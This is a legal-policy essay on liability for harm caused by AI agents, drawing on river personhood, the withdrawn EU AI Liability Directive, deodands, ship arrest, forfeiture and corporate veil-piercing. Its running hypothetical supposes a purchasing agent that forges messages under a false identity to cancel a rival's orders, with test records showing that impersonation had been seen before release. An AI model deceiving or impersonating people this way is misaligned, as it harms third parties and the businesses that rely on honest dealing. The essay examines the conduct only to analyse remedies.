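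New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, under the name Te Awa Tupua. Two people, one representing the Crown and the other the Whanganui iwi (Māori tribes), hold the office of Te Pou Tupua. Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* explains that they speak for the river and may act only in its interests. One of the first two, Dame Tariana Turia, stepped down in 2021. RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new ‘face and voice’ of Whanganui River* reported that Keria Ponga replaced her and that the officeholders would serve for the next three years.

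The river example therefore supports Rajagopalan's claim that the law can find and replace the humans in charge. It is a weaker precedent for making them pay, because the office exists to protect the river, not to compensate people the river harms. The question of compensation arose in India in 2017, after the Uttarakhand High Court declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and appointed officials as their guardians. The state government asked the Supreme Court, among other things, who would have to compensate flood victims. The Supreme Court suspended the high court's ruling.

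Rajagopalan argues that AI agents reverse the arrangement the law uses for rivers. When a river has legal status, humans make decisions for it, so the law only has to supervise those humans. An AI agent makes its own decisions without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for it. Making the agent a legal person would give a plaintiff a defendant to name, but no representative to question, no assets to seize and no way to stop the agent. Rajagopalan would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars, which require someone to register the machine, carry financial responsibility for it and suspend it when necessary.

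Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, quotes Rajagopalan as saying that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counters, much as Salib and Goldstein do, that an agent with its own goals could respond to rewards and punishments. Either way, the three firms in the purchasing case are easy to identify, so the rival's main problem is getting the evidence.

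### Europe's attempt to make the evidence available

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposal that never became law, would have helped victims obtain evidence and draw conclusions from it. Suppose a company rejects a job applicant on the advice of an AI system, and the applicant suspects that the developer trained it on unsuitable data. Because European law classes hiring systems as high-risk, a court could have ordered the developer to disclose its records if the applicant showed that a claim was plausible, even before the applicant sued.

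If the developer refused to comply with the order, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. McCormick (2022) notes in *New EU liability rules on AI* that the developer could rebut this presumption but would have had a strong incentive to comply. Without the presumption, the applicant would have to prove the breach. Once the breach was presumed or proved, the court could also presume that it had caused the system's bad advice, if this was reasonably likely and the applicant had shown that the advice led to the loss. The developer could try to rebut that presumption too.

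Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticises vague conditions in the proposal, such as "plausibility", and points out that the proposal left the meaning of fault to each country's law. An explanatory passage in the proposal also suggested that the rules would not apply where the system only advised a human who made the final decision. So even the job applicant might have lost if a recruiter had glanced at the system's advice before sending the rejection.

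The directive would have done little for the rival. Its first article, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, limits the disclosure rules to high-risk systems, and software that buys stock would probably not count as high-risk. For other systems, a court could presume causation only if proving it was excessively difficult. The rival would also have had to show that someone breached a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of loss.

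On 11 February 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal, giving "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason. The decision looked abrupt. Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) notes that Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, had opened a six-week consultation only eight days earlier. The decision also came just after the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* adds that technology companies had been pushing for simpler rules.

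Vance's speech probably did not decide the matter. According to Verfassungsblog, the proposal was already in trouble because European countries have very different tort laws and have long struggled to agree on common ones. Members of the European Parliament also disagreed about whether they needed the directive. Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. By then the Commission had already announced its decision to withdraw the proposal, and it formally did so in October.

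### Secrets, expense and figureheads

American courts already let each side demand relevant documents from the other before trial, so an American rival would not need a directive to ask for the agent's logs, provided they exist. A federal judge can tell jurors to assume that electronic records were unfavorable to a company that destroyed them to keep them from its opponent, but this penalty does not apply to a company that never made any. If warnings in a log can prove that a developer foresaw the harm, a cautious lawyer may advise the developer to log less. Mukherjee and Chang want legislatures to require record-keeping for high-risk systems, which again might not include the purchasing agent. A court could discourage developers from logging less by treating the absence of logs as a failure of care in itself.

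Trade secrets are another obstacle. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a company keep its credit-scoring formula secret. Mukherjee and Chang would rely on protective orders, under which a court restricts who may see the evidence and how they may use it. The rival would probably have to accept such an order, because it competes with the wholesaler and the purchasing records reveal the wholesaler's suppliers and prices. The rival's lawyers and experts might see the logs while its managers could not.

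The experts also cost money. If it took $300,000 to analyse the three firms' records, the rival might spend that to recover $6 million, but a shop that had lost $20,000 would give up. Judges can appoint their own experts, as Mukherjee and Chang suggest, though someone still has to pay them. The expense is a serious weakness in a method that requires every victim to reconstruct how a system came to behave as it did. A presumption of fault would move much of the cost to the firms, which already have the records.

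A responsible officer, of the kind Rajagopalan's history suggests, would be easier to find. She describes an officeholder as someone the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace, but a court could do all of this just as easily to a figurehead. Brensing observes that the guardians in Uttarakhand came from the same authorities that had failed to control the rivers' pollution for decades. The wholesaler could likewise name a junior employee who would take the blame despite being unable to read the agent's logs or change its settings. A useful rule would require the officer to have access to the agent's records and the power to stop it, and would also keep the wholesaler liable.

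### The records the rival would need

The rival would start with its suppliers, who have the forged messages, and then seek records from all three firms.

| Who has the records | What to ask for | What they might prove |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | The forged messages, with sending addresses and times | The messages came from the wholesaler's agent, and the suppliers believed them |
| Wholesaler | Instructions, settings, the agent's logs, and alerts to staff | Someone knew about the deception, or ignored warnings of it |
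| Software firm | Test results, earlier complaints, and safeguards it considered but rejected | It knew that the agent impersonated people and could have prevented it |
| Laboratory | Tests of the model for deception, and warnings to customers | It knew of the tendency and did not disclose it |

The rival would gain most from proof that a purchasing manager had read an alert that the agent was writing under a false name, and had let the agent continue. Because a human would then have known, the rival could sue for deliberate interference with its contracts, and the wholesaler, as the manager's employer, would probably owe the full $6 million.

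If the records show only that the software firm had seen impersonations in its tests and released the agent anyway, the rival would have good evidence of negligence. A court that follows the broad rule against recovering financial losses could still dismiss the claim, because Operational Agency helps to prove fault but does not change which losses are recoverable. If the court allowed the claim and assigned 90 per cent of the responsibility to the software firm and 10 per cent to the wholesaler, the firm would owe $5.4 million but has only $5 million. The rival would be $400,000 short unless it could legally collect the shortfall from the wholesaler.

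The records might also show that everyone had been careful. Mukherjee and Chang would find no fault if neither a reasonable developer nor the system had predicted the harm and weak safeguards had not enabled it. They regard this as necessary protection for responsible developers. The rival would then have spent its $300,000 and recovered nothing. A legislature could avoid this by making the wholesaler pay the rival first, regardless of fault, and letting the three firms use the records to divide the cost.

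## Does making a thing answerable help those it injures? The history of ships and deodands

Ships are the best example for people who want machines to be answerable. If a foreign freighter sinks a fishing boat, the boat's owner can ask a court to seize and sell the freighter without first finding out who owns it. Leibo and colleagues want courts to have a similar power over an AI agent whose owner has died or disappeared. Sceptics reply that a freighter is worth seizing only because it is valuable and somebody wants it back, and that shipowners have used the same legal fiction to pay less than they owed. English and American courts held objects answerable for centuries, and both sides can find support in that history.

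### Deodands and the railways

Until 1846, an English coroner's jury could declare that an object or animal had caused a person's death. The thing then became a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". Its owner had to give up the thing, or the value the jury put on it, to the Crown or to a local lord who held the Crown's rights, even if nobody was at fault. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes a thirteenth-century case in which a drunk Londoner fell from the top of a staircase and the jury valued the stair at sixpence.

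The dead person's family had no right to this money, although officials sometimes passed it on. In 1825, the widow of a hairdresser received the £50 deodand on the coach and horses that had run him over. Jurors could also bargain with owners. In 1833, a jury apparently got a shipowner to support a widow by threatening him with a deodand.

Other juries used deodands to express disapproval. The Spectator reported in 1840 that jurors had set a deodand of £10 on a steam-carriage that crashed into a silversmith's shop, because they thought such vehicles too dangerous for common roads. Railway companies faced deodands of up to £2,000 that year. On Christmas Eve 1841, nine people died when a Great Western train ran into a landslide at Sonning. The company had put its third-class passengers between the engine and heavy goods, and the goods crushed their coaches.

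The Sonning jury placed "great blame" on the company and set a deodand of £1,000. *The Times* reported that friends of the dead would get £100 for each victim. When the friends applied to the local lord of the manor, he replied that the money might not be his to give. Kirton-Darling reports that the company's accounts show no payment to the lord, though the company did pay hospital bills for the injured.

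Judges struck down many of the large awards on technical grounds. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and member of Parliament, told the House of Commons about a £2,000 deodand against a railway that had kept on an employee with a record of gross misconduct. Wakley had asked the Attorney-General beforehand whether the award would survive a challenge, and the Attorney-General had said it would. The Court of Queen's Bench overturned the award anyway.

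In August 1846, Parliament abolished deodands and passed Lord Campbell's Act, which let families sue for damages when someone's wrongdoing killed a relative. One member, Wortley, objected that deodands had given the poor cheap and quick compensation, and warned that they would now have to sue some railway servant who was "a man of straw". Kirton-Darling thinks he was largely right. Families had to prove negligence and financial loss in an expensive lawsuit, and judges treated workers as having accepted the dangers of their jobs.

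The deodand was a poor way to compensate families, who depended on the goodwill of jurors, judges and whoever received the money. It worked better as a sanction because it put pressure on railway directors, who took inquests seriously enough to attend them with lawyers. Abolition removed that pressure and gave families a right to sue that many could not afford to use.

### How to sue a ship

A lawsuit against a ship is an action in rem, Latin for "against a thing". It often begins with a maritime lien, a claim on the ship that arises when the harm occurs and survives a sale to a new owner. The Federal Court of Australia's *Tisand (Pty) Ltd v The Owners of the Ship MV "Cape Moreton"* (2005) lists the main liens under Australian law: salvage, damage done by the ship, the crew's wages and money the captain has spent for the ship. For most other claims, the person who would be personally liable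 must still own or lease the ship when the lawsuit starts. The claim against the *Cape Moreton* failed because the company that would have been liable had already sold the ship, although the Liberian register still named that company as the owner.

The claimant next asks the court for a warrant of arrest. An officer serves the papers on the ship, which then cannot leave port. An idle ship costs its owner money every day, so the owner usually offers security, either a bond or a written promise from an insurer. The court releases the ship, and the claimant continues the lawsuit against the security. Under American federal rules, a court cannot demand a bond larger than the ship's value, even if the claim is larger.

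If nobody provides security, the court can sell the ship. The buyer takes it free of earlier claims, and the court divides the money in a fixed order. Suppose an American court sells a ship for $10 million. It first deducts $400,000 for its own costs and for guarding the ship, and then pays the crew $600,000 in unpaid wages. Next, it pays $6 million to the victim of a collision, and the remaining $3 million goes to a bank that had lent $8 million against the ship. The victim is paid in full, although the bank's loan is older.

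Few owners let the process get this far. Arrest works mainly by forcing an owner or insurer to put up money when they might have ignored a letter from a foreign lawyer.

### A violent captain and a compulsory pilot

The owners of the brig *Malek Adhel* lost it because of a captain they had trusted. It left New York on 30 June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage under Joseph Nunez, who began to chase and fire at other ships. He had forgotten to wind his chronometer, the clock he needed for navigation, and stopped one ship to check it. His men took a jar of sweetmeats, a dog and twenty dollars from a Portuguese ship. Nunez had demanded the money as the price of the shot he had fired at it. He fired at an English ship until his powder ran out, and offered $500 to any of his crew who would bring its captain aboard. In Brazil the crew told the American consul what had happened, and an American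 warship seized the brig.

In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), Justice Joseph Story of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a ship's owners must lose it because it had attacked other vessels, although the government admitted that they had neither authorised nor imagined the attacks. An 1819 statute against piracy made any vessel that attacked another subject to forfeiture, with no exception for innocent owners. Story wrote that admiralty courts commonly treat the vessel "as the offender" because this is the only adequate way to suppress such wrongs or to secure compensation for the victims. He knew this was a fiction, as did John Marshall, an earlier judge whom he quoted. Marshall had accepted that lifeless matter cannot commit an offence, but pointed out that a ship is set in motion by its crew.

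The owners got their cargo back, because the statute did not mention cargo and Story would not extend the penalty to innocent people without a clear rule. The victims received nothing from the sale of the brig, because the statute divided the proceeds between the government and the sailors who had captured it. Story's argument about compensation therefore fitted other maritime cases better than the one he was deciding.

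The victims did benefit in the U.S. Supreme Court's *The China* (1868). On 15 July 1863, the steamship *China* was leaving New York for Liverpool when it hit and sank the brig *Kentucky*. The collision was entirely the fault of the licensed pilot directing the steamship. New York required foreign ships to take the first licensed pilot who offered, so the *China*'s owners argued that it would be unjust to make them pay for the mistakes of a pilot the state had forced on them.

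Justice Noah Swayne agreed that the owners of the *China* had been forced to take the pilot, but held the ship liable. He reasoned that the collision itself had created a lien on the ship, whether or not the pilot was the owners' employee. A claim against the pilot alone, he added, would often be "a mere delusion", since the greater the damage, the less likely the pilot could pay for it. The owners had benefited from the pilot's work and could sue him themselves.

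The fiction made a difference here. In 1901, the same court held that a French shipping company was not personally liable when a compulsory pilot damaged a pier in New York. If the *Kentucky*'s owners had been unable to sue the ship itself, they would probably have had a claim only against the pilot.

English courts had reached the opposite result, because they held that a ship was not liable unless its owners were. Sir Robert Phillimore, an English judge, called the exemption for compulsory pilots "fruitful of injustice". Parliament ended it in the Pilotage Act 1913, which made owners liable for a compulsory pilot as for any other. English victims thus got the same protection as the *Kentucky*'s owners through a rule about who pays, without the fiction that a ship had done wrong.

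### Holmes on the ship as a wrongdoer

The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. argued in *The Common Law* (1881) that such cases make sense only if the law treats the ship as if it were a person. He imagined an owner who leases out a ship with no captain or crew. The lessee's captain carelessly hits another vessel. The owner has done nothing wrong and employs none of the people who did, yet the victim can have the ship sold. Holmes contrasted this with a stable keeper who hires out a horse and cart. If the customer runs someone down, nobody thinks the victim may take the horse.

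Holmes traced the difference to an ancient desire for revenge on whatever had caused an injury, which he also saw behind deodands and the Roman practice of surrendering a slave. In his account, people keep a rule after forgetting why it began, then think of a sensible reason for it. The sensible reason for suing ships is that a foreign owner may be out of reach while the ship is in port. Holmes accepted that this reason helped the practice survive, but did not think it was the origin.

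The evidence for the revenge theory is weaker than Holmes suggested. Kirton-Darling cites research that casts doubt on whether juries who declared a deodand were calling the object evil, and the jurors who bargained with shipowners plainly had other purposes. Swayne traced the liability of ships to medieval commercial customs, under which an owner could escape further liability by abandoning the ship to the creditors. That looks more like a rule about security for debts than like revenge.

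Holmes's observation that a rule can outlive its reason matters more for AI agents than the rule's origin. Courts seized ships because owners were far away and ships were valuable. A legislature that copied the procedure for software would need to check whether the software's owners are out of reach and whether the software is valuable.

### The English view that the owner is the real defendant

In 1997, in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, the House of Lords abandoned the idea of the ship as defendant. The case, summarised in Casemine's *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd*, began in 1987, when fire broke out in a hold of a ship carrying munitions to India. The crew threw part of the cargo overboard, and the Indian government claimed that the heat had ruined the rest. It sued the shipping company in India for the jettisoned items only and won about £7,200. It also began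 an action in rem in England for the whole cargo, worth about £2.6 million, and served the papers on another ship belonging to the same company.

An English statute prevents a claimant who has won a judgment abroad from suing again on the same grounds if the parties are the same. India argued that the parties were different because it had sued a company in India and a ship in England. The Lords held that the company, as the ship's owner, was the real defendant from the moment the claim was served on the ship or the company acknowledged it, so India lost its £2.6 million claim. They relied partly on earlier cases in which English judges had refused to hear claims against foreign governments' ships because suing a government's ship meant suing the government.

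Critics of the decision point to maritime liens, which a claimant can enforce against a buyer who had nothing to do with the accident. Such a lawsuit is hard to describe as a way of reaching the wrongdoer. The English view therefore explains liens badly, though it explains most claims well, since most require the liable person to own the ship.

Victims can also gain from the English view. Since *The Dictator* (1892), an owner who defends the ship in an English court has risked personal liability for the whole claim, even if it exceeds the ship's value. American rules let an owner defend the ship without exposing any other property. If judges applied these approaches to the purchasing agent, a wholesaler that contested the seizure would risk its $30 million in an English court but only the agent's account in an American one.

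### How owners turned the ship's value into a limit

Once a lawyer describes the ship as the wrongdoer, they can easily go on to argue that the victim can recover only the ship. Congress set a similar limit in the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, but its reason was to encourage investment in American shipping. The Act generally limits an owner's liability to the value of the ship and its earnings from the voyage, provided that the loss happened without the owner's "privity or knowledge", which roughly means the owner's own fault or awareness. When a company owns the ship, the Act protects the company itself, in addition to the protection that limited liability already gives its shareholders.

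Courts measure the ship's value after the accident, so the worse the wreck, the less the owner may have to pay. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, its owner asked an American court to limit its liability to about $92,000, the value of the recovered lifeboats plus the money from fares and freight. The claims came to more than $16 million.

The best-known recent case under the Act involves the container ship *Dali*, which hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge on 26 March 2024. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Within a week, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. They calculated this figure by taking the ship's value of up to $90 million, subtracting the cost of repairs and salvage, and adding about $1 million of freight.

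The companies have since paid or promised far more than the limit they had asked for. WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026) reports that they agreed to pay the state of Maryland $2.25 billion, although the terms may let them recover some of it. The agreed sum is more than fifty times that limit and twenty-five times the most the ship was worth before the accident. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims* reports that the companies and their insurers have also settled all the death and injury claims, and that only 10 of the original 54 civil claims remained by August 2026.

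The settlements do not prove that the limit would have failed in court, since companies settle for many reasons and these settlements include no admission of wrongdoing. WCBM's *Baltimore, business owners fight Dali owners’ bid to limit liability* (2026) reported that the city and local businesses were still fighting the request in July. But the value of the *Dali* could never have covered the cost of the bridge. Maryland got its money from companies and insurers that could pay much more than the damaged ship was worth.

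People who had lost only money did worse. On 25 August 2026, Judge James Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic loss. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, explains that Bredar relied on *Robins Dry Dock*, a 1927 Supreme Court case about a damaged propeller that kept a ship out of use for two weeks. *Robins* is the maritime version of the rule against recovering purely financial losses in negligence, so a sugar refiner and dockworkers who had lost shifts got nothing from this lawsuit. The city may still claim for its own water main under the river, the county may try to prove that it owns damaged waterways and shoreline, and four claims for damaged cargo continue, so the limit could still matter to these claimants.

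The rival faces the same obstacle in negligence and would still face it if they could name and seize the thing that did the damage.

The *Dali*'s owner and manager have tried to move part of the cost to the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, by alleging that it designed a dangerous ship. A federal judge dismissed their lawsuit in August, according to WTOP News' *Judge dismisses Dali owner's lawsuit against shipbuilder over Key Bridge collapse* (2026), and they have asked an appeals court to revive it, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*. Similarly, a wholesaler that had paid the rival might sue the software firm, and the rival would not have to wait for the result.

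### How governments took property from innocent owners

In a civil forfeiture lawsuit, a government takes property on the ground that someone used it in a crime, and does not have to convict the owner. Forfeiture can therefore punish an owner who had no control over how the property was used, which is the opposite fault to limitation's protection of owners who controlled the ship.

In 1988, Detroit police caught John Bennis with a prostitute in a car that he owned jointly with his wife, Tina, and that they had bought for $600. Tina had not known what he was doing, but a Michigan court ordered the whole car forfeited as a public nuisance. The judge declined to give her half its value, partly because so little would remain after costs. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four, citing the *Malek Adhel* among other cases.

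Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, thought the old ship cases had depended on conditions at sea. An owner might be abroad, and a court could hardly investigate how carefully he had chosen a captain. Tina Bennis lived locally and could have testified about what she knew. The majority kept the rule for ships without the circumstances that had justified it, much as Holmes had described. West's *Arbitrations, Admiralty actions in rem and the arrest of ships* opens with a remark that fits Bennis's case: "A fiction is not a satisfactory ground for taking one man’s property".

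Congress responded to such cases in 2000 by giving innocent owners a defence against most federal forfeitures. Owners must prove either that they did not know about the crime or that they did what they reasonably could to stop it once they knew.

A forfeiture law for AI agents would need a similar defence. If police could take any computer on which an AI agent had committed a crime, a hosting company might lose servers worth $2 million because one customer's agent had run on them for an afternoon. The customer would lose only the afternoon's rent, and the victim might get nothing, since forfeited property usually goes to the government.

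### What seizing the purchasing agent would yield

A court officer who came to arrest the purchasing agent would find a program, some settings and an account. The program would sell for little at auction, because the software firm can sell the same product to anyone and the laboratory owns the underlying model. If the settings and purchasing records sold for $30,000, and securing and selling them cost the court $20,000, the rival would receive the remaining $10,000 plus the full $200,000 from the account. The total of $210,000 would cover 3.5 per cent of its loss.

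Even that assumes the money is still there. An agent can spend everything in its account in seconds, while a ship takes days to reach another country. A lien that arose at the moment of the forgery would not help much if the agent had since paid the money to honest suppliers, because a court would be reluctant to make them return it.

The scarce stock might be worth more than the agent. If the wholesaler's warehouse holds $1.5 million of goods that the agent bought after cancelling the rival's orders, a lien on those goods would bring the rival's total to $1.71 million. But the nearest maritime equivalent is the cargo of the *Malek Adhel*, which the court returned to its innocent owners. A legislature would have to depart from that precedent to give the stock to the rival.

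Arresting the agent would also put little pressure on the wholesaler, which, unlike a shipowner, could replace what the court had seized with an identical copy. A judge could forbid this only by giving an order to the wholesaler, and once the wholesaler is in court, the rival would do better to claim the $6 million from it directly. If the wholesaler offered a bond to release the agent, a court following the American maritime rule would cap the bond at the value of the agent and its account.

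A limit like the one in the 1851 Act would make matters worse. The wholesaler's managers did not know about the forgeries, so they could argue that the company owed no more than the agent was worth afterwards. If the agent had spent its account down to $15,000, the rival would be entitled to roughly that amount.

Some AI agents are more like ships. An agent that drives a truck or flies a large drone comes with a machine that a court can impound and that the owner will want back. An agent that has $3 million in a bank but no identifiable owner is also worth suing, because a judge can order the bank to freeze the account. If the money is in a cryptocurrency wallet that only the agent can open, there may be nobody the judge can order to freeze it.

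Maritime lawyers have found a better way to deal with the largest losses. Under an international convention of 1969 and its later versions, the registered owner of an oil tanker is liable for pollution, with few exceptions, even if no one was negligent. Tankers carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The owner can usually limit its liability, but companies that receive oil pay into a separate fund that covers part of the remainder. A fisherman whose catch is ruined therefore has someone to claim from even if the owner has vanished and the tanker has sunk. If compulsory insurance for purchasing agents worked the same way, the rival could claim directly from the insurer without seizing anything.

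## Does separate legal personality protect the people behind it? The record of companies

Congress had to pass a special statute to limit what shipowners could lose. A company's owners now get a similar limit automatically and ordinarily lose no more than they invested. Arbel and colleagues would give the same protection to the human owners of an A-corp, their proposed AI-run company, since they see no evidence so far for treating it differently from other companies. They also expect it to be easy to hold an A-corp responsible for its acts. If an AI agent acted under the company's identity, the company could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent had exceeded its powers.

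*From Slaves to Synths* (2026) predicts the opposite, that people would hide behind "synthetic fronts", and notes that corporate law already struggles with owners who take risks at other people's expense. Courts have heard cases about companies for long enough that their decisions can be used to test both predictions.

### A legal person with owners behind it

In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from taking over a college that held a royal charter. Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible", with only the powers its charter gave it, but he held that the charter was a contract and that the state could not rewrite it. Justice Joseph Story added that a state granting a charter could reserve the power to amend it later, and states began to do so. A legislature that created AI companies would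 be wise to reserve the same power.

*Dartmouth College* did not settle who pays when a corporation cannot. According to *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson, 1991), most American states had accepted limited liability by the middle of the nineteenth century, but California did not do so until 1931. Until then, someone who owned a tenth of a Californian company was liable, for up to three years, for a tenth of each debt the company took on while they held the shares. Shareholders in many American banks could also lose their investment and then owe the same amount again. These businesses were all legal persons, so separate personality and limited liability are different rules, and a legislature can adopt one without the other.

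In *Salomon v A Salomon & Co* (1897), the two rules together protected a man who owned almost all of a company's shares. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, had sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 shares and his wife and five children held one each. The company owed him £10,000 of the price, secured on its assets. When it failed soon afterwards, that debt ranked ahead of the ordinary creditors, who stood to get nothing. The lower courts made Salomon responsible for the company's debts. The House of Lords reversed them, and Lord Herschell asked why it should matter to a creditor whether seven people owned the capital or only one.

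That is a fair question to ask a leather supplier, who could have demanded payment in advance, but a poor one to ask the victim of a forgery. The wholesaler in the purchasing case could copy Salomon by putting $20,000 into its purchasing subsidiary as share capital and lending it the other $180,000, secured on the account. After the forgeries, the wholesaler would collect its loan first and the rival would get the remaining $20,000, unless a bankruptcy court found the arrangement unfair and ranked the loan behind the rival's claim.

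Supporters of AI companies have a better precedent in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad's managers had given sugar refiners secret rebates, violating a federal statute that treated what employees did within their jobs as the company's own acts. The railroad objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders, and in Savigny's theory a company has no will with which to commit a crime. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because companies by then carried on most of the country's commerce, and Congress could hardly control that commerce without punishing them. The trial court had fined both the railroad ($108,000) and its assistant traffic manager ($6,000), so the company's liability was added to the employee's, but a company run entirely by software might have no human employee to fine.

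American companies gained the constitutional right to equal protection without a reasoned opinion from the Supreme Court on whether they should have it. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), the Court decided a tax dispute on a narrow point about fences. Before the argument, the chief justice had remarked that the judges all thought the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of equal protection covered corporations. The court's reporter printed the remark at the head of the case, and later judges cited it as authority. This gave railroads a constitutional argument against taxes and regulation.

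### Ten companies with two taxis each

In 1962 a taxi ran down a man named Walkovszky in New York City. The taxi belonged to the Seon Cab Corporation, which owned two cabs and carried $10,000 of liability insurance, the legal minimum. William Carlton held shares in ten such companies. Walkovszky alleged that they were really one business, with shared finances, garages and staff, and he sued Carlton personally.

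In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court rejected Walkovszky's claim as he had first presented it. Judge Stanley Fuld reasoned that the law allows people to form companies in order to avoid personal liability. Walkovszky might be able to collect from all ten companies if they were one business, but to collect from Carlton personally he had to show that Carlton was actually doing business for himself. Fuld added that if $10,000 of insurance was too little, the legislature should raise the minimum. Judge Kenneth Keating, dissenting, thought that the owners had deliberately underfunded the companies, and that the legislature had not meant the minimum to protect people who could afford more insurance. Walkovszky rewrote his complaint, and the courts allowed the new version to proceed.

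If the wholesaler had divided its $200,000 among ten purchasing companies, Fuld's distinction would affect how much the rival could collect. Treating the companies as one business would raise the amount from $20,000 to $200,000, but the rival still couldn't collect from the wholesaler's own $30 million.

Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, use a small taxi company to explain why owners divide a fleet among separate companies. When a company buys another cab, it increases what the victims of its existing cabs can collect. The owner can avoid this by buying the cab through a new company.

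English judges have accepted the same kind of planning. *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (2015) examines *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), in which Americans with asbestos disease tried to collect from an English parent company that had sold asbestos in the United States through subsidiaries. The Court of Appeal ruled against them, holding that a corporate group may arrange its affairs so that future liabilities fall on one member and not on the rest. The judges described the right to do this as "inherent in our corporate law", without saying that it was desirable.

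### How often courts look behind a company

When a judge disregards a company's separate existence and makes its owner pay, lawyers say the court has pierced the corporate veil. The usual grounds are that the owner misled people about the company, mixed its money with their own, or gave it too little money for its business. Judges often explain these decisions with labels such as "alter ego" or "instrumentality". Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, complained in 1926 that the "mists of metaphor" still surrounded the subject.

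Thompson counted the outcomes of about 1,600 American decisions reported up to 1985.

| Type of case | Share in which the court pierced the veil |
|---|---|
| All cases | 40% |
| One individual owns the company | 50% |
| Claimant seeks to reach a parent company | 37% |
| Claim arises from a contract | 42% |
| Claim arises from a tort | 31% |
| Company has publicly traded shares | 0 of 9 cases |

The difference between contract and tort surprised many lawyers, because tort victims never chose to deal with the company. The difference exists partly because many contract cases involve a misleading statement to the claimant, and courts nearly always pierce the veil when they find one. But contract claimants did better even with those cases excluded.

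In a larger collection of 2,908 decisions up to 2006, claimants succeeded in 48.5 per cent of cases, about 52 per cent against individuals and 41 per cent against companies. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2015) reports lower rates than Thompson's, but finds no significant downward trend when it combines the studies made since. British courts disregard a company's separate personality less often. *Disregarding the Salomon Principle* (Dignam and Oh, 2018) found a low overall success rate in 213 cases from 1885 to 2014, although claims of fraud or deception were much more likely to succeed.

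These percentages don't measure an injured person's chance of being paid, because most lawsuits settle, many decisions go unreported, and a victim with a hopeless case may never sue. They do suggest that judges pierce the veil too often for owners to feel safe, but too unpredictably for victims to rely on it. Boyd and Hoffman (2010) concluded in *Disputing Limited Liability* that defendants can do very little to protect themselves, other than being very large.

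Veil-piercing decisions are less arbitrary than the language courts use to explain them. Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil*, examined recent cases that claimants had won. In about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owner had deceived the creditors or improperly taken money out of the company. Neither ground fits the purchasing case well. The agent deceived the suppliers about who was writing to them, but nobody deceived the rival about the subsidiary's finances. And if the subsidiary resells its stock to the wholesaler at cost, it has no profit for the wholesaler to take out. The rival would have to persuade a judge that preventing the subsidiary from earning a profit is as bad as taking money out of it.

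### Why a company with little money takes less care

A person or company with too few assets to pay what a court awards is judgment-proof. Limited liability lets a rich owner act through a judgment-proof company, which affects how much care the owner takes to prevent harm.

Suppose the purchasing agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $6 million loss, and that having an employee approve its messages would cost $20,000 a year and halve that chance. The expected loss would fall from $60,000 to $30,000 a year, so an owner liable for the full loss would gain by hiring the employee. A subsidiary with only $200,000 can lose no more than that. Its expected loss would fall from $2,000 to $1,000, which does not justify spending $20,000. The precaution is worth buying only for a company with more than $4 million to lose.

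These figures assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing if harm occurs, while one that skips it pays what it can. The subsidiary would still skip the precaution, because it costs $20,000 and the expected loss from skipping it is $2,000. The threshold falls to $2 million, still ten times what the subsidiary has.

Hansmann and Kraakman point out that limited liability also keeps open businesses that ought to close. If the agent earned the subsidiary $25,000 a year and caused $60,000 of expected harm, society as a whole would be better off without it. The wholesaler would still keep the agent running, because the wholesaler would expect to lose only $2,000 of the $25,000. An owner can do even better by closing the company before victims discover their injuries, because state law generally lets victims pursue the former shareholders for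 only three to five years afterwards, and for no more than the shareholders received.

### Evidence from polluters and other dangerous businesses

Real managers also care about regulators, customers and their own reputations, so they may be more cautious than this arithmetic predicts. The best evidence comes from a change in American law on toxic waste. A 1980 statute lets the federal government make whoever owns or operates a contaminated site pay to clean it up. When a subsidiary could not pay, some federal appeals courts held its parent liable as an operator because the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely because it could have. Other courts required grounds for piercing the veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting plant itself.

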